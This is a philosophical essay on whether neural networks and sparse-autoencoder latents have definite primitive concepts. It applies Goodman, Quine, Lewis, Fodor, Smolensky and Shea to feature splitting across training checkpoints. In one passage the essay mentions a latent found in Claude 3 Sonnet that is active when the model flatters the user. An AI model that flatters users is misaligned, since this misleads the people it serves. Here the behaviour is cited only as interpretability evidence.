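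Goodman did think that Carnap's method of extracting qualities could fail. The method sorts experiences into the largest groups whose members all resemble one another, and treats each group as a quality. Take six bars with these colours: green and black, black, black and red, red, green, and all three. Bars resemble each other if they share a colour, and the method finds one group for each colour. Two small changes upset it:

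- If the plain green bar becomes black and green, green never occurs without black. Every green bar then belongs to the group for black, and the method finds no group for green.
- If the three-coloured bar instead becomes green and red, it resembles the green-and-black bar and the black-and-red bar, which also resemble each other. The method groups these three, although they have no colour in common.

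Peng and colleagues rule out the first kind of failure by assuming that each atom sometimes occurs without each of the others. But we can call either result a failure only if we already know the real colours. Goodman knew them because he chose the bars, just as researchers know the features in their artificial data.

His most famous example concerns prediction. Something is "grue" if it is green and examined before some future date, say 1 January 2050, or if it is blue and not examined before then. "Bleen" is the same with the colours swapped. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. But someone who concludes that all emeralds are grue expects an emerald first examined in 2051 to be blue.

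Goodman argued that whether a colour word's definition includes a date depends on which words you start with. He was answering the objection that "grue" is defined using a date. For people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", the definition of "green" includes one: something is green if it is grue and examined before 2050, or bleen and not examined by then. This has the same structure as the example of P, Q and R. Among things that are either green or blue, let P be "examined before 2050" and Q be "green". Then "exactly one of P and Q" means "bleen".

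Goodman's own solution was to trust "green" because people have used it in many more past predictions. He called this entrenchment. It makes the choice depend on the history of a language and not on any property of greenness.

The grue example also shows that the choice between interdefinable primitives can matter a great deal to a learner. The learner in the dax example began by giving shorter hypotheses a higher probability. Two learners who do this with different primitives can draw different conclusions from the same evidence. A psychologist might then infer their primitives from how they generalise, but only by making an assumption about how strongly they prefer short hypotheses.

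### Quine on facts that do not exist

W. V. O. Quine made a stronger claim than Goodman's about bases. He argued that two different ways of translating a language could both be correct, with no fact about which is the right one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* distinguishes two versions of this claim.

In the first, the translations agree about whole sentences but differ about what the words refer to. One translator renders a sentence as "There's a rabbit" and another as "There are undetached rabbit parts". Quine's general recipe for constructing such cases is to replace every physical object with its complement, which is everything in space and time except that object, and to reinterpret every predicate to match. "Rover is a dog" then means that Rover's complement is the complement of a dog, which is true in exactly the same circumstances as the original.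 Asking the speaker what she means doesn't help, because we have to translate her answer too.

In the second version, even whole sentences have correct translations that differ in their overall meaning. Quine had no proof of this and later called it a conjecture.

Quine distinguished a missing fact from missing evidence. He thought that if a question about someone's beliefs has an answer, the answer consists in some physical state of that person, even if we can't identify it. The fact is missing only if nothing in the person's nervous system, and so nothing they would do in any situation, decides the question. Quine suggested that belief in the essential nobility of man may be such a case, since it is hard to tell apart from lip service.

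Two translators could likewise attribute P and Q to a speaker, or P and R, and account equally well for everything she says. By Quine's standard, this doesn't show that there is no fact about her primitives, because her brain might still work differently depending on which pair she has. His rabbit example is also weaker evidence about primitives than it may seem, because a speaker's simple word is still simple even if a translator needs three English words for it.

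### Lewis on natural properties

David Lewis replied to this kind of argument in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) by holding that some properties are more natural than others. He still accepted that there is a property for every set of things, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction* explains, so being R is as much a property as being red. But things that share a natural property resemble each other, and natural properties appear in the laws of nature. Dorr and Hawthorne's *Naturalness* gives an example: for Lewis, having a negative charge is a far more natural property than either having a negative charge or belonging to a spoon.

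*Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* traces how Lewis also used naturalness to answer puzzles about meaning. On his view, if two interpretations fit a speaker's behaviour equally well, the better one gives her words more natural meanings. So her word "green" means green rather than grue, and her word "rabbit" refers to rabbits rather than to their complements.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, Lewis thought that the perfectly natural properties together fix every truth, and that no smaller selection of them does. In the example, any two of P, Q and R fix everything about size and redness, and none of them is enough alone. Lewis's requirement therefore rules out all three being basic, but doesn't determine which two are. Resemblance is more helpful, because a large blue ball and a small red ball are both R, but being R gives them nothing obvious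 in common.

Philosophers disagree about whether such a ranking of properties exists. *Is Naturalness Natural?* raises the awkward possibility that being perfectly natural is itself not a very natural property. Even if Lewis is right, a ranking of properties in the world doesn't determine which concepts are primitive in a mind. Being a doorknob is presumably far less natural than having a negative charge, but someone could have DOORKNOB as a primitive concept and have built the concept of negative charge from other concepts in a physics class.

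### Four things that "indeterminate" can mean

Someone who says that a mind's or a network's primitives are indeterminate could be making any of four claims:

| Claim | An everyday example |
|---|---|
| The evidence does not settle the answer | How many trees stood in a certain forest in 1500? |
| The answer depends on a chosen grain or purpose | How long is the coast of Britain? (A shorter ruler gives a greater length.) |
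| The choice is between equivalent notations | Is it 20 degrees Celsius or 68 degrees Fahrenheit? |
| There is no fact | If Caesar had been in charge in the Korean War, would he have used the atom bomb or catapults? |

A question can be open because evidence is missing or because its answer depends on a choice of scale. Someone who knew every physical fact could say how many trees there were, but she would have to ask what length of ruler to use before giving the length of the coast.

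We can tell a choice of grain from a choice of notation by checking whether we can translate in both directions without losing information. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ only in notation, because we can convert either into the other. A map of a coast drawn in 100-kilometre steps differs in grain from one drawn in 1-kilometre steps, because the coarse map leaves out bays and we can't recover the fine map from it. By this test, P and Q differ from P and R only in notation. An SAE with one latent for mathematics differs in grain from one with separate latents for algebra and topology if the wider SAE carries information that the narrower one lacks.

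Two answers differ only in notation if they no longer conflict after translation, as with 20 degrees Celsius and 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The two answers in Quine's example of Caesar can't both be true, and no physical fact seems to favour either, so a fact may be missing. But if the context of a conversation decides how up to date to imagine Caesar, the question is like asking how long a coastline is, which has an answer once a scale of measurement is chosen.

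Two sides can disagree about the facts even when each has its own word, so one easy mistake with these tests is to treat any such dispute as a matter of notation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) points out that we could call people "human1" as evolutionary biologists understand them and "human2" as creationists do. The biologists and creationists would still disagree about whether people have nonhuman ancestors.

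Adding "relative to" does not always answer the original question, and the other mistake is to think it does. Goodman noted that Herodotus wrote that the kings of Sparta had two votes, while Thucydides wrote that they had one. "According to Herodotus, the kings had two votes" is true, but only as a statement about what Herodotus wrote, so it doesn't settle how many votes the kings had. Similarly, "MATHEMATICS is primitive relative to a dictionary of 512 latents" may describe only the dictionary.

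### Fodor's answer: look inside the symbol

For Fodor, a concept is a symbol in the mind, and it is complex only if other symbols are parts of it, whether or not someone could define it.

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn explained the idea by comparing two simple machines that infer A from "A&B". The first writes symbols on a tape, and whenever it has written an expression of the form "X&Y", it also writes X. The second is a network in which activity in a node labelled "A&B" causes activity in a node labelled "A".

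Both machines get the right answer. On the tape, the expression "A&B" contains the expression "A", and the machine's rule uses this. In the network, the node labelled "A&B" does not contain a node for A. Its label has parts, but the network would work the same way with any other label, or with none. The same is true of the labels researchers give to latents, so calling a latent "algebra and topology" does not show that it has a part for each subject.

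On Fodor's account, the difference between the two languages is more than notation, because we can find out by inspection which one a machine uses. One machine could have single marks for P and Q and write R as a longer expression containing both, while another could have single marks for P and R and write Q as the longer expression. The machines have the same expressive power, but anyone who can inspect their tapes and rules can tell them apart.

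Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that a symbol's parts must be symbols with meanings of their own, so a symbol that involves many neurons need not be complex. Appearing in a symbol's definition doesn't make something a part of it either. Even if every cup has a handle by definition, HAS-A-HANDLE is no more part of the symbol CUP than the phrase "is an unmarried man" is part of the phrase "is a bachelor".

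They also argue that a set of active features cannot replace a structured symbol. Suppose a network represents "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" with six features: John as agent, loving, Mary as patient, Bill as agent, hating, and Sally as patient. "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" would have the same six features. Adding features such as "the one who loves Mary" would distinguish the two sentences, but the network would then need roughly as many primitive features as there are sentences. An SAE's list of active latents has the same problem, although the list also includes each latent's strength.

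### Does a vector have parts?

Paul Smolensky took up the challenge with a method called the tensor product, which uses vectors for roles as well as for things. Let John be (1, 2) and Mary be (3, 1). Simply adding them gives (4, 3), whoever loves whom. Now let the role of lover be (1, 1) and the role of loved one be (1, −1), and multiply each number for a person by each number for their role:

| | John loves Mary | Mary loves John |
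|---|---|---|
| Lover | (1, 1, 2, 2) | (3, 3, 1, 1) |
| Loved one | (3, −3, 1, −1) | (1, −1, 2, −2) |
| Sum | (4, −2, 3, 1) | (4, 2, 3, −1) |

The sums differ, and a network can recover the people from them. It finds the lover by averaging each pair of numbers. In the first sum, the pairs are 4 and −2, and 3 and 1. Their averages are 1 and 2, which is John. Half the difference within each pair gives 3 and 1, which is Mary.

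Fodor and McLaughlin (1991), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, were not persuaded that John is part of this vector. Nobody can write "A&B" without writing "A", but a network can have the activations 4, −2, 3 and 1 without having John's vector anywhere. They argued that parts which are not actually present cannot cause anything. And a vector has no unique parts, because it is a sum of other vectors in endlessly many ways. For example:

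(2, 1) = 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1)

(2, 1) = 2 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (0.8, −0.6)

All four directions have length 1, and both sums use strengths of 2 and 1, so an SAE's sparsity penalty would be the same for both. Nothing about the vector (2, 1) alone makes either pair its real parts.

According to Hadley, Fodor and McLaughlin's case against Smolensky also rests on the claim that, as a matter of natural law, people who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. It's therefore not enough that someone can build a network with both abilities. Hadley doubts that, if their analysis is right, any connectionist system then in existence would have met this standard. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* argues that Fodor and Pylyshyn's original argument fails, but that their conclusion survives the counterexamples that Smolensky and others proposed.

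Smolensky accepted that the parts of a tensor product are not separately present the way marks on a tape are, but he held that they still explain what the network does. Although the activity of individual units causes the output, we understand why the output is right only by seeing that the vector combines John as lover with Mary as loved one.

This reply needs a way to pick out the right parts, because someone who took the roles to be (1, 0) and (0, 1) would read the same four numbers as two other people, (4, 3) and (−2, 1). The network's own operations could settle which parts are right. If later layers average within each pair and use the result as they use John's vector elsewhere, the network treats the lover as a unit.

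Even a string's parts depend on such operations to some extent. The marks "2 + 3" appear in "2 + 3 × 4", but they are not a part of the expression for a calculator that multiplies first, because it never adds 2 and 3. Fodor still has an advantage, since a short string has only a few candidate parts and a vector has infinitely many.

Other vectors can narrow down the choice of pair. If many inputs produce multiples of (1, 0), the first pair of directions describes each of those inputs with one active direction, while the second pair needs two. Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem relies on this kind of short description. But the network does not necessarily use the shorter description. A neuron that reads (2, 1) along (1, 0) gets 2, and so does one that reads it along (0.6, 0.8), so telling the two neurons apart also requires other inputs. And if a layer has neurons that read along all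 four directions, its operations do not single out either pair.

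## Does Fodor's argument have a definite target in a trained network?

Fodor wrote about human minds, so the version of his argument in this table is a reconstruction for neural networks. It compares checkpoints, which are copies of a network's weights saved at different points in training. The right-hand column marks the steps that need one definite set of primitives.

| Step | Does it need one definite set? |
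|---|---|
| 1. At an early checkpoint, the network can represent whatever it can build from its primitive concepts. | No. Interdefinable sets give the same range. |
| 2. To learn a new concept, it must form a hypothesis from concepts it already has. | No |
| 3. If the new concept is outside the range in step 1, it cannot form the hypothesis, so it cannot learn the concept. | No |
| 4. A primitive concept is outside that range until the network has it. | Yes. A concept can be primitive in one set and complex in another. |
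| 5. Most concepts in the network at a later checkpoint are primitive. | Yes, and it also needs a way to count concepts. |
| 6. So the network has not learned most of its concepts. | Yes, because it relies on steps 4 and 5. |

The 1975 version of the argument needs only steps 1 to 3, and the 1981 version needs all six. The 2008 version uses a stronger form of step 2, in which anyone who can form the hypothesis already has the concept.

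Step 4 also has a problem with timing. A network might at first represent algebra by combining a feature for mathematics with one for symbols, and later develop a single direction for algebra that has no parts. ALGEBRA would then be primitive at the later checkpoint, even though the network could already build it from other concepts at the earlier one.

### The range of what a network can represent

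The target of the 1975 version depends on which contents a network can represent, and there are two ways to understand this. Rule and Piantadosi apply the argument to all the weight settings a network could have. The architecture fixes the possible settings, and training selects one of them without adding any. On this reading, the argument has a definite target and a true conclusion. But the conclusion is weak, because a network with random weights "has" ALGEBRA as long as some other setting of its weights would represent algebra.

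The more interesting range is what a network can represent with its weights at one checkpoint. This range can grow during training. An SAE's dictionary is an imperfect guide to it. Dictionaries of different widths are not interdefinable, since wider ones include novel latents that carry information the narrower ones lack. Using a narrow dictionary to measure the range would therefore underestimate it, but the range itself doesn't depend on which SAE a researcher trains.

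Interdefinable sets raise a different difficulty, because they give a network the same range only if it can compute the definitions. Take P ("large"), Q ("red") and R ("exactly one of the two") again. Suppose a neuron is active when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. For the neuron to compute R from P and Q, each input's weight must exceed the threshold on its own, but the sum of the two weights must not. The threshold also can't be negative, since the neuron must be inactive when neither input is present. No choice of weights and threshold meets all these conditions.

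There are 16 possible true-or-false functions of P and Q, and a single neuron of this kind can compute 14 of them, all except R and its opposite. If it receives P and R instead, it can compute all except Q and its opposite. With a second layer of neurons, a network can compute all 16 from either pair. So a network with few layers left may be able to compute different functions depending on which pair it starts from, in which case even the 1975 version depends partly on the choice of primitives.

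### A computer with nothing left to gain

Rule and Piantadosi question whether expressive power can grow at all. A Turing-universal system can carry out every possible computation, given enough time and memory. They argue that people are such systems, partly because people can learn universal programming languages and reason about how programs in them behave. If concepts are computations, then nobody can acquire a concept outside their original range. Fodor's conclusion about expressive power would then be true, but it would apply to any way of acquiring concepts, not just learning.

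This reply is harder to apply to a language model. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that researchers have proved limits on what transformers can compute under various constraints. Transformers cannot solve some problems without a change to the architecture or to how the model is run. A model that processes a text once, through a fixed number of layers, is therefore not a universal computer in the relevant sense.

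It is also doubtful that a system has every concept just because it can run every computation. Many philosophers hold that what a mental state is about depends partly on the outside world. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, recalls Hilary Putnam's example of a distant planet where the liquid that looks like water has a different chemistry. People there have no beliefs about water, even if their brains work just like ours. A universal computer with no connection to water would also have no beliefs about it. Rule and Piantadosi try to stay neutral about what gives concepts their content, but their reply works only if the right computation is enough to do so.

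Their second argument concerns minds with limited resources, and it applies better to networks. A mind that can combine at most five symbols at once cannot express a concept that takes six primitives. But it can combine three of the primitives into a named chunk, do the same with the other three, and then express the concept with two symbols. Chunking has extended what this mind can express. Fodor granted that a natural language can help a thinker in much this way, but he thought memory limits were irrelevant. Rule and Piantadosi reply that actual people always have such limits.

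In a network with a fixed number of layers, if an early layer computes R, a single neuron in the next layer can use R directly, which it could not do if it received only P and Q. Training that makes R available earlier therefore extends what the remaining layers can compute. Rule and Piantadosi do not discuss this case, but it follows the same pattern as theirs. The gain is the same whether we call R a new primitive or a stored composite, so we can show that a network has gained expressive power without first listing its primitives.

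### How many primitives?

The 1981 version does need such a list. To show that nearly all single-word concepts are primitive, Fodor needed some concepts to count and a way to sort them into primitive and complex.

Rule and Piantadosi object that every concept must have some structure. They compare concepts to computer files. A text file usually isn't made of simpler files, but it is made of bits. Likewise, DACHSHUND may contain no simpler concepts and still consist of simpler computations. If DACHSHUND and CAT had no internal differences, a mind could not tell them apart. This is obvious in a network, where every direction is a pattern across many neurons.

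This does not show that DACHSHUND is complex in Fodor's sense, and Rule and Piantadosi don't claim that it does. They target the assumption in step 2 that a learner has to build hypotheses out of concepts. But their argument also shows why counting primitive computations would not help us assess the 1981 version, so we have to count concepts instead. They point out that there are endlessly many universal systems with only one primitive, and that whatever is primitive in one is composite in another. The number of primitives would then depend on which system we used to describe the mind.

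For people, Fodor could start from the words of a language. A network has no comparable list, and its latents are a poor substitute. Take the earlier example of ten colours and ten shapes, where the large dictionary has a latent for each combination:

| What we treat as primitive | Latents in the dictionary | Primitive latents |
|---|---|---|
| Colours and shapes, using the small dictionary | 20 | 20 |
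| Colours and shapes, using the large dictionary | 100 | 0 |
| Combinations, using the large dictionary | 100 | 100 |

The claim that nearly all concepts with their own latent are primitive is true in the first and last rows and false in the middle one. Nobody knows which row applies to a language model.

There may be no definite number of features to count. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, notes that features are directions in a continuous space, so there is always another direction between any two. If all of these were features, there would be infinitely many. Grindrod replies that this conflicts with our intuitions about meaning, since we would not expect a meaningful feature halfway between one for salt and one for air conditioning. That seems right for this pair, but Mistral 7B represents "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday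 on its circle of days, so some intermediate directions do mean something. Researchers have to find out how many features a region of the space contains, and there may be no single answer where meanings vary continuously.

### Does training test hypotheses?

The 2008 version of Fodor's argument does not distinguish primitive from complex concepts, so feature splitting does not undermine it. The argument depends on the claim that all learning is hypothesis testing.

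The example of the daxes shows how a simple network could learn without doing anything that looks like this. Give it one input for small and one for red, each either 1 or 0, and let its output be w₁ × small + w₂ × red. Both weights start at zero. After each example, training changes each weight by half the error multiplied by that weight's input:

| Example | Correct output | Actual output | w₁ afterwards | w₂ afterwards |
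|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small blue object | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Large red object | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Large blue object | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Small blue object again | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Large red object again | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If an output above 0.5 means "dax", the network now picks out exactly the objects that are small or red. Unlike the earlier learner, it never assigned a probability to the hypothesis that "dax" means "small or red", or compared that hypothesis with others. It had one pair of weights at a time, which training changed in response to errors.

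The 2008 version of Fodor's argument works only if a learner must think of a hypothesis before confirming it, and this network does not think about the settings it might reach later. A defender of Fodor could still call every pair of weights a hypothesis. Rule and Piantadosi describe the training of deep networks this way, treating each setting of the weights as a different hypothesis about how to get from data to judgements. But Fodor insisted, in his exchange with Smolensky, that a range of possible end states isn't enough for hypothesis testing. By that standard, the 2008 version doesn't apply to this network. Fodor could still say that the network acquired the concept without learning it, which would make the disagreement partly about the word "learning".

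Rule and Piantadosi accept that their point about structure is no answer to the 2008 version. They respond by replacing the yes-or-no question of whether a mind has a concept with a matter of degree:

degree of possession = T(c) − R(c)

T(c) is the amount of information needed to specify concept c, and R(c) is how much of it the mind must get from its environment to select c. They illustrate this with a word processor that has 19 unlabelled buttons, each of which inserts one chapter of *The Hobbit*. By their estimate, the text contains about 587,000 bits of information, but the user supplies only about 57 bits by pressing the buttons in the right order. The program already contains almost all the rest. A program with just a keyboard can produce the same text, but the user has to supply nearly all the information.

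On this account, confirming a hypothesis is a way of partly acquiring a concept, because it reduces the information needed to select that hypothesis next time. The measure T(c) requires no list of primitives, so it avoids the question of which concepts are primitive, but it depends somewhat on the language in which we specify the concept. Rule and Piantadosi cite a result that changing the language changes T(c) by at most a constant, but for a simple concept that constant could be larger than T(c).

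### New representations without earlier ones

In *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content*, Shea extends the objection to hypothesis testing. Fodor assumed that any psychological explanation of how a new representation develops must appeal to what earlier representations mean. Shea argues that neural networks are counterexamples.

Shea's main case is NETtalk, a network that Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained in the 1980s to convert English text into pronunciation symbols. Before training, the weights leading to its middle layer were arbitrary. Activity in that layer already correlated with many properties of the text, as almost any effect correlates with its causes, but Shea argues that it did not yet represent any of them. After training, the layer's activity fell into two groups of patterns, one for vowels and one for consonants, and later processing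 used this distinction to produce the pronunciation.

Shea applies Fodor's own theory of meaning to the result. The vowel patterns also correlate with certain letter shapes, but plausibly only because they correlate with vowels, a correlation that helped the network get the pronunciation right. So by Fodor's theory, the patterns represent vowels. We can explain how they came to do so by describing correlations, errors and changes to weights, without saying that the network inferred anything from the meaning of an earlier state.

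This also answers a dilemma that Fodor posed for anyone who says that networks spread their representations over many units. If those units are just neurons, he argued, the claim is only about how a brain implements a mind. If they are representations, new representations are built from old ones, which is the approach he thought had failed. Shea replies that the units can be neither, because they can carry information that training uses without individually representing anything. For example, one network for classifying colours had 96 inputs, which encoded 12 measurements of reflected light as eight binary digits each. A single digit means nothing by itself, since its value depends on its place in a number.

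Fodor could still say that this is triggering rather than learning. Shea's best response concerns infants, who seem to be born with a tendency to look at face-like patterns and later come to recognise particular people. If seeing John merely triggered a child's concept of John, it would be an accident that the child had to see John rather than someone else. But on the theory of face recognition that Shea uses, the child has to see John because learning extracts what is distinctive about his face. NETtalk likewise could not have found the difference between vowels and consonants from arbitrary data.

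### One latent early in training, two later

Shea concludes that networks can develop new primitive representations. Feature splitting makes it hard to tell whether they have. Suppose researchers train an SAE on an early checkpoint of a language model and find a latent for mathematics. At a later checkpoint, they find one for algebra and another for topology. The case is invented, and so are these two-dimensional activation vectors:

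| Text | Early checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra | (1, 0.1) | (1, 1) |
| Topology | (1, −0.1) | (1, −1) |

A single latent along (1, 0) reconstructs the early vectors with a squared error of only 0.01, but the later ones with an error of 1. With a sparsity penalty of λ = 0.3, and ignoring the slight shrinking of activations, replacing that latent with two separate ones lowers the loss by less than 0.01 per text at the early checkpoint and by about 0.88 at the later one. An SAE with few latents to spare would therefore use one latent early in training and two later. There are at least three ways to describe what happened:

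- **New primitives.** The model acquired ALGEBRA and TOPOLOGY. At the later checkpoint their directions are perpendicular, and the old direction for mathematics is just their average.
- **New composites.** The model still has MATHEMATICS, along (1, 0). It now combines this with a strong signal along the second axis, which is positive for algebra and negative for topology.
- **Finer measurement.** The model distinguished algebra from topology all along, by 0.1 in either direction. The SAE gave the two subjects their own latents only once the difference was large.

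All three descriptions fit the numbers, although the third leaves out that the difference became ten times larger. Calling the new concepts composites also leaves open where the signal along the second axis comes from. If the model already used that signal elsewhere, for instance to tell symbols from shapes, ALGEBRA may be a new combination of old parts. If the signal is new, the model has acquired one new primitive rather than the two in the first description. Fodor made a similar point to Mandler about the concept BARK.

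Suppose instead that the early vectors for algebra and topology had been identical, and that no other part of the model distinguished the two subjects. If the model later distinguished them, finer measurement could not explain the change. The model would have gained the ability to represent a difference, whether we called the result new primitives or new composites. The question of expressive power, which matters for the 1975 version of Fodor's argument, would then have a definite answer, even if the question of which concepts are primitive did not.

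Real checkpoints are harder to compare because separately trained SAEs have separate dictionaries. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) explains that ordinary SAEs can't show which concepts two checkpoints share, and uses crosscoders instead. A crosscoder learns one list of latents for several checkpoints and gives each latent a separate direction at each one. Comparing the lengths of a latent's directions shows whether it belongs mainly to one checkpoint. In the invented example, the direction of a latent for the second axis would be ten times longer at the later checkpoint, so the latent would look almost entirely new even though the difference it represents was there from the start.

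*Learning to Read Out* (2026) compares several approaches on Pythia-160M, which has public checkpoints. An SAE trained on the last checkpoint failed on early ones. Separate SAEs for 32 checkpoints could reconstruct each one, but needed many more active latents. Dictionaries that covered all the checkpoints kept a common list of latents and stayed sparse, but needed extra parameters for each checkpoint. A common list lets researchers follow a latent through training, but it doesn't show that the latent is primitive. The crosscoder's training objective also favors latents shared between checkpoints, so some of the continuity may come from the method.

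If there is no fact about whether ALGEBRA is primitive in a model, Fodor's defenders cannot use its primitiveness to show that the model did not learn it, and his critics cannot claim that training refuted him by creating a new primitive. In NETtalk, the input layer represented letters throughout. Shea says that the letters only caused the vowel patterns and did not define them, while a critic might treat VOWEL as a complex concept built from letters in context. This disagreement does not affect Shea's case against hypothesis testing, which concerns how the patterns developed, but it makes his claim that the result is primitive harder to defend.

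How serious the problem is depends on the kind of indeterminacy. If researchers only lack evidence, the 1981 version of Fodor's argument has a target they haven't found yet. If the answer depends on the chosen grain, the 1981 version has a different target at each grain, and "the model learned ALGEBRA" could be true at one and false at another. If the choice is only a matter of notation, or there is no fact at all, the 1981 version has no target, although the 1975 version may still have one.

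### Are latents concepts?

Latents are the analyst's instruments, so one could reply that splitting shows nothing about the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats methods for finding features as approximations shaped by their own assumptions, and warns that a candidate feature may be only one of many representations of a concept. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that in a real language model, one concept usually corresponds to several units of an SAE and one unit to several concepts. A network could indeed have definite primitives that SAEs describe badly, but until someone identifies them in another way, we have no way to apply the 1981 version to a particular concept.

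Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question whether a network has a definite set of primitive concepts to identify. In their view, researchers treat feature splitting as a problem because they assume that a network has "One True Decomposition". Biologists work without a similar assumption. They can describe a neuron's firing as one step in a larger mechanism or explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels, and neither level is more real than the other. Williams and colleagues recommend judging a decomposition by how well it helps us understand, predict and change what a network does.

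This is sensible advice for someone who wants to control a model, but it doesn't fully answer the question about primitives. A neuron and its ion channels belong to different levels, so a description of each can be true. But MATHEMATICS and ALGEBRA are both concepts, so whether one is part of the other is a question within a single level. It would also be odd if an engineer's goals determined whether a model had learned ALGEBRA. If pluralism is right even within one level, the better conclusion is that steps 4 to 6 lack a definite target.

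Another reply is that features are not concepts, so an argument about concepts does not apply to them. Part of the difficulty is that "feature" has several meanings. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things the word is used for: single neurons, directions, entries in an SAE's dictionary and parts of a circuit. Williams and colleagues add that researchers use it both for something inside the network and for what that thing represents. In the invented example, the direction that stands for algebra changed between checkpoints, but that alone does not show that its meaning changed.

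Some features may not be concepts. Chalmers's example is a latent that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet, which is active when the model flatters the user. Someone can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, so the latent may correspond to a way of behaving. Other latents might stand for whole propositions, such as that some code is unsafe, or for attitudes such as uncertainty. Few of the latents that Grindrod sampled from Gemma 2 2B looked like basic building blocks of meaning. One was for the keyword "namespace" in computer code, and another was for the phrase "working on".

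Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, defend the opposite view. They argue that a feature can function as a concept by bringing together different appearances of one thing. Claude's latent for the Golden Gate Bridge responds to pictures and to descriptions in many languages, and is most active when the bridge is the topic. Amplifying it makes the model talk about the bridge. They say training produces such features by adjusting the model's weights. They mention splitting and absorption as reasons to doubt what SAEs find, but expect better methods to help.

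Even if the latent works like a concept, it could still be complex. A combination of features for bridges, San Francisco and famous landmarks might pass the same tests. Denying that features are concepts doesn't remove Fodor's problem either. Shea points out that Fodor's reasons for nativism apply equally to simpler representations that are not parts of thoughts. If a learner needs existing representations to form a hypothesis, it makes little difference whether we call them concepts.

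Grindrod asks more directly whether latents could be the parts of a word's meaning. An SAE rebuilds an activation vector by adding up latents, but Grindrod uses a counterexample to argue that this doesn't make the latents parts of the meaning. If we printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns, many columns would be interchangeable, and we could put words back together from a common stock of them. But the columns would be parts of the printed sheets, not of the words' meanings.

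In *Moby-Dick*, Ishmael speaks of "growing grim about the mouth". Grindrod looked up which latents from *Towards Monosemanticity* were active on "growing" in a version of this sentence. Four made a noticeable contribution: one for forms of "grow", one for words ending in "-ing", one for words that tend to come before "me" or "myself", and one for verbs about the body. Together they describe the word's role in the sentence quite well. But most of the contribution comes from the first, whose meaning is almost the same as that of the word it is supposed to help explain.

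Fodor called this kind of trouble the residuum problem. If RED consists of COLOURED and something else, that other part must pick out red things among coloured ones. But then it already seems to pick out red things without help, and COLOURED is redundant. The same puzzle arises if ALGEBRA consists of MATHEMATICS and a remainder. We can always get a remainder by subtracting one direction from another, but it may not mean anything by itself. If it means "symbols" and the model also uses it in texts about other subjects, ALGEBRA plausibly has two parts. If it only ever means "algebra", we haven't found a simpler part to replace ALGEBRA.

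### What if the network implements symbols?

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that neural networks either cannot explain why people who can think one thought can also think closely related ones, or can explain it only by implementing a system of symbols. If a language model implements such a system, Fodor's argument has a definite target, because the model's primitives are the symbols that have no other symbols as parts. Latents would then matter only as evidence of what those symbols are.

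There is some evidence for structure of this kind. Millière and Buckner describe experiments in which language models mark which attribute belongs to which thing by adding a common vector to both. They say it is still debated whether such mechanisms amount to a classical system of symbols. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) argues that SAEs can be derived from Smolensky's tensor products, which combine things with roles. In its experiments, the true concepts were pairs, such as the word "actor" in the role of subject. A latent for such a pair would be complex, because it would have the word and the role as parts. Ordinary TopK SAEs reconstructed the vectors well but matched the pairs less closely than SAEs trained with the pairs as a guide. So an SAE trained only for sparse reconstruction doesn't reliably reveal the structure, even when that structure is known.

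Even if we found the network's symbols, the argument would still have a gap. Suppose a network has separate symbols for P, Q and R, where R means "exactly one of P and Q", and computes each directly from its inputs. None of the three symbols contains another, so by Fodor's standard all three are primitive. But if the network had P and Q first, and enough layers to combine them, it could have expressed "exactly one of P and Q" before it had a symbol for R. Step 4 would then be false, because R would be a primitive concept that the network could already express.

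## What would a test of primitiveness have to show?

A network could have a symbol for R that contains no other symbol, even though it could already define R from P and Q. Whether R is primitive then depends on what "primitive" means, even if we know all the facts about the network. The word has at least five possible meanings, and each suggests a different test. A primitive could be a unit whose physical pattern has no parts, a unit that no other features define, a unit in the shortest description of the activation vectors, a unit that later layers use as a whole, or a unit that appears in every dictionary.

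### What any test must do

Fodor's argument is about the network, so whether ALGEBRA counts as primitive should not change when an analyst trains a wider SAE, changes the random seed, or compares latents by activation instead of direction. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) drops this requirement. It treats a unit as atomic if an explanation doesn't divide it further, at a level of detail the analyst fixes in advance. That is reasonable for explaining a model's output to people, but it makes primitiveness the analyst's choice. Consistency is also not enough, because a test that classified every latent as primitive would be consistent.

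The test must concern something the network uses. A simple classifier can often detect a property in activation vectors even when that property doesn't drive the model's answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) discusses this problem.

A test of primitiveness must also specify whether it applies to the vehicle or the content. Philosophers call the physical pattern that carries a meaning the vehicle, and the meaning itself the content. The written word "bachelor" has eight letters and its meaning arguably has two parts, "unmarried" and "man", but no letter stands for either part. A latent's content can also be unclear, because what activates the latent may differ from what it makes the model produce. *From Input to Output* (2026) compares the two for 215 latents and finds different concepts in 70.7% of cases. For example, one latent responds to tourism but makes the model more likely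 to produce the names of particular destinations.

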